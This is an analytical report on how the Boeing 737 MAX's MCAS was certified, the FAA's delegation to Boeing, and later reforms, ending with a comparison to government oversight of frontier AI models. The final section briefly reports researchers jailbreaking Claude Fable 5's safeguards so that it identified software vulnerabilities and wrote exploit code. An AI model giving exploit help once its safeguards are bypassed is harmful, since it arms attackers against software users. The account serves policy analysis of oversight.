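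A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. With the new engines, the MAX tended to pitch its nose up as it approached a stall. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a large movable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally move the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, which means setting it so that the aircraft holds its pitch without constant pressure on the controls.

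The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS then reset and could push it down again. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft after the crashes.

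*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX on October 28, 2018. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but didn't mention using the switches.

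The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, and all 189 people aboard died.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

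An airliner should survive the failure of one sensor whatever the reason for it, but some people blamed the airlines. Investigators rejected photographs that the Lion Air mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair, because the photographs showed a different aircraft. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, though both captains had more than 5,000.

### How the function grew

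Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker based on its 767. The most detailed technical account of the MAX version is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel the FAA set up with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

At first Boeing wanted MCAS mainly for steep turns at high speed, where the MAX risked failing the FAA's handling requirements. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The tail has less effect in slower air, so the stabilizer has to move further to produce the same response. In March 2016 the MAX program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Christopher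 Hart, who chaired the JATR, said a "relatively benign" system had become "much more aggressive".

Revision C of Boeing's MCAS requirements covered only high speeds, revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The system safety assessment was not updated after revision C, and the JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision.

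Boeing said that high speed was the critical case, so extending the function to low speeds didn't require a new assessment. This makes some sense for a single movement of a given size, because the air pushes harder on the tail at high speed. But it is a poor reason to skip a new assessment when the function could now move the stabilizer further, and do so repeatedly close to the ground.

The changed product rule also left the sensors out of the review, because it covers only changes and the areas they affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS didn't affect them. Although MCAS depended on the sensors, the rule didn't cover unchanged parts that affect a change.

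### Hazardous instead of catastrophic

Boeing classified a false MCAS activation as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and set a target probability of one in ten million. In its calculation, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and maneuvers. The system itself therefore needed a failure rate of only about one in ten thousand.

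The JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and wasn't meant for this calculation. The more basic problem is that a faulty sensor can set off MCAS in an ordinary climb, as it did in both accidents, so the rarity of extreme maneuvers gave passengers little protection.

The classification also depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

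Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In November 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". At the same rate, MCAS would cause 2.7 degrees of movement in ten seconds unless it reached its limit first. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, according to the House committee's staff.

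The four-second figure comes from the FAA's guidance for flight tests. Test pilots know which failure is coming, so under the guidance they wait before recovering, to imitate a pilot who doesn't know. Manufacturers seem to have used this waiting time to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. The JATR found no studies supporting that prediction, but it did find studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also responded much more slowly than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

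A false sensor reading also sets off other alarms, which can distract a crew from the stabilizer's movement. Boeing's analysis of a false activation did not adequately account for these alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, published a report in September 2019 on safety-assessment assumptions and the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. Insurance Journal (2019) summarized the report's recommendations as a call for better flight testing of systems like MCAS.

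Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft back each time. But a crew that flips the cutoff switches before restoring the trim has to restore it by turning a wheel by hand. The force this takes rises with speed and with how far out of trim the aircraft is. The cutoff switches, which saved the first Lion Air crew, therefore work much better when pilots use them early or after trimming.

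Pilot reaction times were still in dispute after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure.

If Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could hardly have kept the single-sensor design, because fail-safe design principles don't allow one failure to destroy an aircraft. Boeing's analysis of combined failures might also have exposed the problem, but for the sensors it covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody looked again at the failure of one sensor, which is far more likely and which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

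### Whether the software met its requirements

The JATR's 12 main recommendations concentrate on the safety assessment and on ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing whole aircraft and their systems. None concerns DO-178C, and the investigators' main findings do not include a coding error in MCAS. Work under ARP4754A comes before DO-178C and supplies the requirements that software engineers implement. Boeing had chosen to meet the objectives of ARP4754A, but the panel found many instances in which it had not done so.

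The House committee's staff found that MCAS violated Boeing's own design requirements. Boeing required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft, but it did both in the crashes.

The two findings are compatible, because Boeing had requirements at different levels of detail. MCAS used a table of values for different speeds, and the investigators did not report that the code departed from it. When a sensor reading was false, software that followed the detailed requirements violated the broader ones. A DO-178C reviewer could in principle have noticed this conflict, since software requirements must be consistent with system requirements. But the conflict appears only when someone considers what happens if the sensor is wrong, which is part of the safety assessment.

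The fault therefore lay mainly in the work that precedes DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon had identified this weakness in general terms. More DO-178C work wouldn't have helped much. A catastrophic classification would have moved the software from level B to level A, but engineers could have done all the extra checking and still delivered the same function.

The MAX did have one software fault that testing should have caught. The approved design for every aircraft included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The supplier's software tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80 percent of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing tested and approved that software in July 2015 without noticing the fault, and later publicly blamed the supplier. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have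 helped a crew, or a mechanic on the ground, identify the bad sensor.

### Whether Boeing and the FAA broke the rules

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff saw this as evidence that the regulations were seriously flawed, because two planes of a compliant design had crashed within five months.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, reached a milder conclusion in February 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations.

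The JATR was less sure that the aircraft complied. It agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a change to an existing type, but it asked the FAA to check the aircraft against three other requirements, including the one on stall behavior. It also couldn't determine how Boeing had shown compliance with the rule on automatic flight guidance.

In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), the committee's two senior Republicans on aviation stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that some assumptions now needed review. That is close to the inspector general's view. The Democratic staff went much further and described "regulatory capture" at the FAA and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing.

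One dispute is whether Boeing should have volunteered information that no rule required it to give. Boeing told the committee that it found no record of sharing the documents that mentioned the ten-second result, and explained that it had no duty to share them. Its engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it. The JATR rejected that view because the MAX version worked differently and used the stabilizer in a way the regulations did not address. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress in May 2019 that MCAS should have been designated safety-critical.

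The FAA could have refused to certify an unsafe design even if it broke no specific rule, so compliance is also a weaker defense than it sounds. But the agency's engineers needed to understand MCAS before they could use that power.

### What the FAA delegated

At first the FAA let Boeing's ODA accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, the documents that set out how Boeing would show compliance. It delegated more as the work progressed, eventually including the system safety documents related to MCAS. The JATR noted that letting a company accept its own certification plans didn't appear to be common elsewhere. Under its 2003 software order, by contrast, the FAA had always kept approval of the software plan.

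Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. That is about 33 people in the ODA for each FAA employee, three times the ratio of designees to FAA staff in 1992. The office's staff included 24 engineers, six of them senior. The office covered five airliner families with two technical staff for each, some of them new to the work. (According to World of Aviation, the inspector general's 2021 audit put the office's staff at 47.)

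The same FAA engineers had to audit Boeing and make the findings that the agency had not delegated. The JATR criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS, and being too little involved, to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It didn't object to delegation in principle, and noted that most aviation authorities use it.

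That belief is plausible, but it needs testing against each failure. The failures were of four kinds: information, competence, independence and escalation.

### Information

The FAA's engineers didn't know what MCAS had become. The House committee's staff and other investigators traced what reached the agency:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation | No evidence that Boeing told it |
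| June 2013 | Employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system | No evidence that it learned the reason |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS | Flight-test staff knew of changes; certification engineers did not |
| June 2016 | An ODA unit member raised concerns about false sensor readings | The unit member did not tell it |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovered that most aircraft lacked a working disagreement alert | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |

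The 2013 decision had a commercial motive. According to the meeting minutes, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

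Hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Accounts differ on how far Boeing hid its changes to MCAS from the FAA. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing did not tell the agency their "scope and potential safety impacts." But according to Courthouse News, the same investigation found that government flight-test staff did hear of the changes, while the certification engineers did not, which was partly a failure of communication inside the FAA. The JATR described scattered information more than concealment.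 Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of the previous 737's paperwork, and had briefed separate FAA groups on different parts.

The FAA would have been more likely to catch this without delegation. An engineer who had to sign the safety assessment would have had reason to ask how far MCAS could move the stabilizer and what triggered it. The JATR thought that engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have opened an issue paper, and that the resulting analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

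But the engineer would have started from an assessment that still described the older, weaker MCAS. Boeing recorded the assumptions behind it in internal documents and gave the FAA a summary. Some of the safety analysis reached the agency only when Boeing was ready for official flight tests, too late to influence the design. To find the problem, the engineer would have had to question a document that looked complete.

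### Competence

Some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience with key technical parts of the MAX. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, even though the safety of MCAS depended on what pilots did within a few seconds. Nobody had marked MCAS as needing a human-factors test, so nobody designed one.

Delegation made this worse. The JATR suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved. We would expect this from Downer's argument, since an agency that delegates the work also loses practice in doing it.

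Without delegation, a competent FAA reviewer could well have objected to the single sensor, since relying on one sensor is a familiar kind of design flaw and a Boeing unit member asked about it in 2015. But the FAA might still have accepted the four-second assumption, because it came from the agency's own guidance.

The FAA would also have needed more staff. If it had taken back all the work with the same 24 engineers, they would have had much less time for each system, and MCAS looked like a minor part of an old system.

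### Independence

In November 2016, near the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed the unit members who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

The survey measured perceptions, and its summary figures don't distinguish a threat from an impatient email. Other evidence supports its results, though. The FAA's Boeing office interviewed unit members and issued a formal finding about undue pressure. The JATR also saw signs of undue pressure, which it attributed partly to conflicting priorities. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the ODA's structure did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

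Without delegation, Boeing could not have affected the FAA's findings by pressuring unit members, but it could still have pressured the engineers who wrote the evidence. The FAA would also still have had its own problem with independence. The House committee's staff reported several cases in which career FAA officials said that managers had overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing. The example they identified concerned lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

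In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them. Many thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

This is reasonably strong evidence that the FAA deferred too much to Boeing, but weaker evidence that deference caused the MCAS failure. In the lightning case, managers overruled specialists who understood the design and objected to it. On MCAS, managers seem to have had no objection to overrule, because their specialists didn't understand the function well enough to raise one.

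The decisions the FAA made itself on the MAX are a better guide to what it might have done without delegation. It let Boeing omit the modern crew-alerting system found on its other airliners, accepting that installing it would be impractical and expensive. FAA staff also raised a good question, on a matter the agency had not delegated, about whether the many small differences from the previous 737 might together require more pilot training. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for such a judgment and that FAA guidance did not require it, and the FAA accepted that answer in January 2016. Boeing was right about the guidance, so the FAA may have been following its ordinary rules rather than favoring Boeing.

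### Escalation

Some people at Boeing saw parts of the danger before the first crash. In December 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, a unit member raised concerns about false readings. Colleagues, including Boeing's test pilots, dismissed the concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

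These concerns did not reach the FAA or, apparently, Teal, who was best placed to act on them. He told the House committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He supervised none of the program's engineers directly ("none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me"), but said he had relied on them.

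Boeing's procedures made it harder for a unit member to go to the FAA. According to the JATR, members had to try to resolve any question or difficulty within the ODA first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only with technical questions about an agreed method of showing compliance, and they then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. A member worried about a manager's reaction would have known that the company would learn of the conversation.

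At least four unit members knew of the ten-second result, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another member knew in 2017 that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a disagreement alert that did not work, and agreed to a plan to delay the repair until 2020. The staff acknowledged that staying silent did not break FAA rules in every case.

Ending delegation would probably not have fixed this problem, and it could have made it worse. Without an ODA, the same people would have been ordinary Boeing engineers with no duty to represent the FAA and even less reason to contact it. An FAA engineer in their place might have found the sensor problem independently, but would have learned of the ten-second result only by knowing which internal Boeing document to ask for.

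## What changed after the 737 MAX, and what the results show

The U.S. Congress responded to the MAX investigations with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law on December 27, 2020. The act kept delegation but changed who approves delegates, whom they may talk to, and which findings the FAA may delegate.

Part of the 2020 Act removed an instruction that Congress itself had given the FAA on October 5, 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash. Congress had told the agency to delegate every function in a company's approved procedures manual unless an inspection or investigation gave it a reason to hold one back.

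### Who may act for the FAA, and whom they may talk to

The FAA must now approve each new ODA unit member at companies that design aircraft. It has 30 days to decide, and it must consider the candidate's technical skill, enforcement record and "good moral character", a requirement it also applies to airline pilots. It can withdraw an approval at any time, and it may not hand these approvals back to the company. Congress also ordered a review of the people who already held these positions at airliner manufacturers.

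This restores part of the older DER system, in which the FAA appointed each engineer. It mostly addresses competence, and the Boeing unit members who knew about the ten-second simulator result and apparently never told the FAA could well have passed such a check.

Neither the FAA nor the company may now forbid a member of the company's delegated certification unit to contact the agency. Boeing's old guidelines allowed direct contact only on narrow technical questions. The FAA must also assign its own advisers to unit members who make findings of compliance at the manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. A member who doubts an assumption should therefore have a specific person at the FAA to call.

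The Act also bans interference by supervisors, but a unit member must report any interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends its results to the FAA. Unless the member also contacts the FAA, the agency first learns of the incident from the employer.

### Critical features and disclosure

The Act limits delegation for any feature, including a novel one, whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, alone or combined with other failures. The FAA must validate the assumptions about how people will behave before it may delegate a finding of compliance for such a feature or the review of its safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt.

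The provision would have covered MCAS, because Boeing classified a false activation as hazardous. The FAA would have had to ask whether airline pilots respond within the assumed four seconds, though it might still have accepted the figure. But the provision depends on a severity classification that the applicant proposes, so a company that wrongly called a failure "major" could avoid it unless the FAA objected.

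For each new airliner, the FAA must also convene a team of specialists in fields such as human factors, flight controls and software. The team advises on which findings the agency should keep rather than delegate. The FAA must answer each recommendation in writing, so a later investigator could see whether managers had overruled their experts.

The disclosure rules follow the MCAS case closely. A manufacturer must give the FAA details of any system that acts without a command from the crew, and must disclose any handling problem that the aircraft can overcome only with software. It must also report later discoveries or design changes that would materially alter its submission. Flight manuals must describe automatic systems like MCAS, so the FAA can no longer agree to leave one out. The Act also required the FAA to make companies that modify an existing airliner list all known system changes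 in a single document at the start, which should help with the scattered paperwork that investigators found on the MAX.

The fines for breaking these rules apply only to knowing violations. If one engineer knows how far a system can move the tail and another knows how slowly a test pilot reacted, the company may fail to connect the two facts even if nobody knowingly withholds anything.

### How quickly the provisions took effect

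Some provisions bound the FAA immediately, but others needed rules, staff or a committee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, listed several missed deadlines a year after the Act passed. Later dates come from the FAA and its auditors:

| Provision | When Congress wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on delegating critical features | Immediately | In December 2021 Senate staff were still urging the FAA to adopt interim measures |
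| Protection from interference | Immediately | The FAA issued a notice in September 2022 and revised it in September 2023 |
| Expert panel on Boeing's ODA | January 2021 | The panel convened in March 2023 |
| Review of the FAA's certification workforce | September 2021 | The FAA missed the deadline and had not finished by December 2021 |
| FAA approval of new unit members | January 2022 | The requirement applies to members selected since then |
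| Safety management systems at manufacturers | December 2024 | The FAA issued the rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 |

A safety management system is a company-wide process for finding hazards and reducing risk before an accident. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing promised to set one up. In October 2024, auditors found that the FAA had still not fully assessed it.

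### The expert panel on Boeing

The panel had seats for 24 people, including NASA specialists, FAA staff, union representatives, airline safety managers and people from other companies with ODAs. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so it had to have support from people with quite different interests. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

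Boeing had reorganized its ODA so that unit members answered to different managers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide who loses work in a downturn. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to their old ones. Company supervisors who controlled a member's pay also took part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA.

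Boeing described many measures for keeping its unit's decisions sound but provided no data on whether they worked when the panel asked for it. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual bonus award for 2022.

The panel also criticized the FAA. Agency employees described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. That resembles what career officials had told House investigators about the Boeing 787. In the cases the panel heard about, FAA managers gave way to Boeing even though the unit members had apparently withstood its pressure.

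These findings rest mainly on interviews, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Boeing hadn't finished its changes when the panel reported. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Some people were injured, but nobody died. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-9 MAX, was about two months old. According to *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*, a news report on the later federal audit, the plug had been missing key bolts.

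The FAA, not Boeing's delegates, had certified this aircraft as fit to fly. It had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself since November 2019, so taking back that authority didn't prevent the failure. The certificate comes at the end of production, when the cabin lining already hides much of the structure. Any inspector at that stage, whether from the FAA or Boeing, depends heavily on records of earlier work.

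The FAA audited the production line, capped 737 MAX production and said it would consider moving delegated functions to independent third parties. "It is time to re-examine the delegation of authority," its Administrator, Mike Whitaker, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). An outside body would not have depended on Boeing for promotions, but it would have needed inspectors who knew Boeing's factories. Two and a half years later, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates.

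Before then, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined how the FAA had been supervising the factories. Its report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), found that the agency had completed more than 300 audits in three years, when its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to examine based on their own experience and the work under way that day, and they rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays. The FAA's database recorded which process an inspector had examined only if the inspector found a problem, so the agency could not tell which of the more than 2,400 processes in the 737's final assembly it had never checked.

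The auditors also criticized the FAA for having no criteria for deciding when to return delegated authority to Boeing. Boeing's reports on allegations of undue pressure lacked required detail, and the FAA had not enforced the requirement. FAA managers had also begun a request to expand what Boeing's ODA could do without knowing that investigations of undue pressure there were still open. This was at least the second time that one part of the agency made a decision about Boeing without information another part held. On the MAX, the FAA's certification engineers had not known things that its flight-test staff knew.

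### Returning the certificates

The FAA took over airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the crashes and for the 787 because of production defects. (Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes the loss of authority to the door plug, but the FAA's own dates are earlier.)

| Date | Who issued the certificates |
|---|---|
| November 26, 2019 | The FAA took over for every 737 MAX |
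| February 15, 2022 | The FAA took over for every 787 |
| September 29, 2025 | Boeing and the FAA began alternating weeks, for some aircraft of both models |
| July 20, 2026 | Boeing resumed for all aircraft of both models |

The FAA had told the Senate Commerce Committee in a letter that it would make sure Boeing's production system was stable before restoring the company's authority to issue certificates. When it restored that authority, the FAA (2026) cited eight months of data from when Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternating weeks. It had seen "comparable production quality findings" whichever of them issued the certificates.

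The two groups alternated weeks, certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a large difference in their findings would probably have meant that one was more lenient. The result is decent evidence that Boeing's inspectors had not become noticeably more lenient than the government's.

The comparison is weaker evidence about rare, serious defects. The FAA's announcement gave no figures, but suppose that each side certified 200 aircraft, and that the FAA would miss a serious hidden fault in 1 aircraft out of 500 and Boeing in 2 out of 500. The expected number of faulty aircraft would be 0.4 in the FAA's group and 0.8 in Boeing's. There would be about a 30 percent chance that neither group contained any, in which case the two would look identical. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and may have been more careful than they will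 be in later years.

The comparison provides very little evidence about delegated design approval. The certificate concerns how well one aircraft matches its approved design, and a perfectly built 737 MAX would still have had the original MCAS. Unit members who approve designs must judge whether a pilot can react in time or whether a failure is hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA never withdrew Boeing's ODA as a whole, and in May 2025 it renewed the authorization for three years. To test design approval in a comparable way, FAA engineers could repeat a random sample of delegated findings without seeing the unit members' conclusions and count the disagreements. That would cost far more than alternating weeks at the end of a production line.

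### Other authorities, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10

After the design failure, foreign authorities checked more for themselves. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA cleared it ten weeks later, after an independent review and its own test flights. Canada also made its own assessment. EASA and Canada both let pilots disable a false stall warning that shakes the control column, an option the FAA's order did not include. EASA also wanted another source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing agreed to develop one for the larger MAX 10 and later add it to aircraft already in service.

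EASA and Canada still validate American certificates, so their loss of trust in the FAA is selective. A manufacturer that persuades the FAA now has less assurance that they will also approve its design. Their scrutiny gives passengers some protection if the FAA makes another mistake, provided that they look at the right system, though both had also validated the original MAX.

Under the 2020 Act, the FAA could not certify a new airliner after December 27, 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. As the deadline arrived, Congress waived this rule for the two versions of the MAX still awaiting certification, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. In return, it required the extra angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings across the MAX fleet.

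Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from certain safety standards while it fixed an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. It withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door-plug blowout. At the end of 2025, neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 had a type certificate. The delay suggests that the FAA had become harder to satisfy, though Boeing also needed time to redesign the anti-ice system.

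### Repair or recurrence

The best evidence that delegation can be repaired comes from production, where the FAA withdrew a function, kept it for more than six years in the case of the MAX, and compared results before giving it back. The withdrawal also partly answers the worry that a large manufacturer's ODA is too big to suspend, because the FAA could take back one task that it had enough inspectors to perform. Taking back design findings would be much harder because they need specialist engineers.

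But production faults continued elsewhere. In February 2024, a month after the blowout, the rudder controls of a United Airlines 737 MAX stuck during landing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*, investigators traced the risk to incorrectly assembled bearings that could freeze, and an Aeromexico 737 MAX had a similar incident in 2023. Neither the FAA nor Boeing could have found such a fault by issuing certificates more carefully at the end of the production line.

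On the engineering side, unit members reported pressure in Boeing's 2016 survey, whistleblowers described it to Senate staff in 2021, and the expert panel and the inspector general both found in 2024 that the problem remained. Some of this may reflect better reporting, since employees with new channels and legal protection will raise cases they once would have kept quiet about. Most of the evidence also predates Boeing's response to the panel, so it can't show whether that response worked.

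Still, Congress left the common cause of the recurring problems in place. Boeing pays the engineers who judge its designs, and the FAA has too few people to repeat much of their work. The new law makes it riskier for a manager to threaten a unit member and easier for the member to call the FAA. It does much less to help an engineer who expects, perhaps correctly, to lose a raise two years later because of an unwelcome finding.

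## Which public bodies have power over frontier AI models

Boeing pays the engineers who review its designs on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA can still refuse the type certificate. No American agency has that power over a frontier AI model, because Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get approval before releasing one.

The FAA can keep an unsafe airliner out of service, set the requirements, demand information, punish violations and judge the technical evidence with its own engineers. Several public bodies hold one or more of these five powers over AI models, but their powers leave gaps.

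### The voluntary American framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

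Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models.

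The NSA's threshold works a little like a software level, since a more dangerous capability brings more scrutiny. But a covered model has no objectives to meet, whereas level A software has 71, and a developer can release a model that does alarmingly well on the classified test. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as a covered model.

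The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the framework could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, and it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the testing.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models for the government. The institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the test results. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in a model, it has no power to make the company fix it.

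### The export-control letter of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The department did not use the voluntary framework, which the agencies were still designing.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a jailbreak, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

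The letter, which arrived on June 12, required Anthropic to have a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

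Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at Commerce. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic and Kessler therefore both cited CAISI, Anthropic on the strength of the safeguards and Kessler on the government's ability to judge the risk. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap,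 but outsiders would need CAISI's analysis to tell.

The US government had also had a chance to find the weakness earlier. Anthropic says the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations worked with it to attack the safeguards in the weeks before release. Another company found the weakness afterwards, and the Commerce Department then acted on it.

On June 26 Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

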